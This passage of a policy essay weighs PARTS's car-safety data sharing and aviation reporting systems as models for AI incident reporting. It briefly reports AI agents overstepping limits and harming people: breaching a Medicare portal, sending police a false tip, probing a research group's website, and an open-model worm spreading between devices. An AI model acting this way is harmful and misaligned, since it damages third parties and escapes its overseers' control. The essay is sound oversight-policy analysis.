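Carmakers tell PARTS which safety features each vehicle has. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, provides funding and police crash reports. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs the partnership, combines the crash reports with the carmakers' data. Each carmaker can compare its own vehicles with the average, while the government sees only combined results. MITRE (2025) describes the agency and the carmakers as peers with an equal voice. Employees of General Motors and NHTSA jointly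 led the methods group for PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

Participation has grown. St. Lawrence reports in *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* that an early phase included eight carmakers with about 70 percent of the market. According to NHTSA, participants now account for about 90 percent of new vehicle sales, and 13 carmakers have contributed data over the years.

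The partnership has also measured how much specific safety features reduce crashes, a kind of result that CAST lacks. Its first study, announced in PARTS's *Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce Front-to-Rear Crashes By 50%*, found that vehicles with both features had about half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead. The second, MITRE's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes and again found that emergency braking halved rear-end crashes. In the latest study, rear-end crashes with injuries fell by nearly 60 percent for equipped models from 2021 to 2023.

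Buyers of well-equipped cars may drive differently from other people, but the PARTS evidence is much stronger than anything available for SE-30. PARTS knows which vehicles have a feature, so it can compare them with those without it. It also has data on millions of crashes, while fatal airline accidents are rare.

PARTS also publishes adoption figures. CollisionWeek reported that by the 2023 model year, 10 of 14 driver assistance features were each on more than half of new vehicles, and five were on more than 90 percent.

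However, PARTS tests shared measurement rather than voluntary commitments, because it does not ask carmakers to promise to install a feature by a certain date. A representative of the partnership told WardsAuto that the industry had developed and introduced these systems voluntarily, but carmakers had been fitting many of them before PARTS could measure their effect. The high adoption figures are therefore not evidence that the partnership caused adoption.

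AI developers could copy the design if they told a neutral organization which safeguards each of their systems had. They would also need an independent source of incident reports. The police record car crashes independently of carmakers, but many AI incidents become known only when a developer searches its own logs.

Self-driving cars are a less encouraging precedent. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines why companies in that field are reluctant to share safety-critical data. It finds that much of the work on the problem has focused on technical tools, while aviation also developed clear governance and non-punitive reporting. Emergency braking is one of many features that sell a car, but data on difficult situations may be what makes one self-driving company's product better than a rival's. AI developers are probably in a similar position.

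### Arguments for and against

The best argument for sharing comes from the Hugging Face incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's failure became known, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Airlines use InfoShare meetings to alert one another to similar problems. If AI developers had had a confidential channel, one company's early discovery could have prompted the others to look for similar incidents before one became public.

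Speed is another advantage. The SAFE draft appeared a week after its alliance formed, and it covers near misses that the state laws leave out. A prompt report would have made a difference in Australia, where OpenAI waited a month to tell the government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

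A reporting deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. A four-day limit starting at detection would have shortened only the time between detection and notification.

Critics also doubt that companies will be candid. A useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same details. Pilots who report promptly to ASRS get limited immunity for inadvertent violations. GovAI therefore recommends trying out similar protections for companies that report early and honestly. A reader of CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* thought lawmakers would find it hard to accept such an offer after so many failures. The difficulty is real, but the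 protection could have exceptions like those for airlines' flight data.

The same reader's more basic objection was that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray from its course even if the pilot says nothing, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its agents. This is mostly right, though victims sometimes notice first. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes another case, in which agents tested by the firm Trajectory Labs repeatedly probed the website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organizations published accounts, and Neely thinks they stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish too. That pressure is absent when an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, which is where embedded evaluators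 would be most useful.

People also disagree about who should run the system. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, supports SAFE in the CircleID article but notes that it has no neutral public body like NASA to receive the reports. SAFE would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Its supporters answer that the draft calls for independent governance and that no single company would control its findings. Techzine reports that the alliance has since moved to the Linux Foundation and that Nvidia has reduced its role. Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, as ASRS does. This seems sensible, since developers outside the alliance could then use the lessons too.

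Even a well-run exchange among the largest companies would miss much of the field. Every Part 121 carrier needs an FAA certificate, so CAST always knew which airlines to reach, whereas anyone can download an open AI model and run it privately. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from device to device. They call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and agents. Starting with the largest developers is still reasonable if their models are the most capable, but their agreement cannot bind other developers.

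Finally, CAST learned from crashes, each of which was limited to one or two aircraft. If the worst AI accident could be far larger than any before it, developers cannot safely wait for a set of well-documented accidents. They could study near misses instead, and AI companies already have enough of them to begin. But the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that records from older designs can miss a hazard in a new one, and AI developers introduce new designs much more often than Boeing does.
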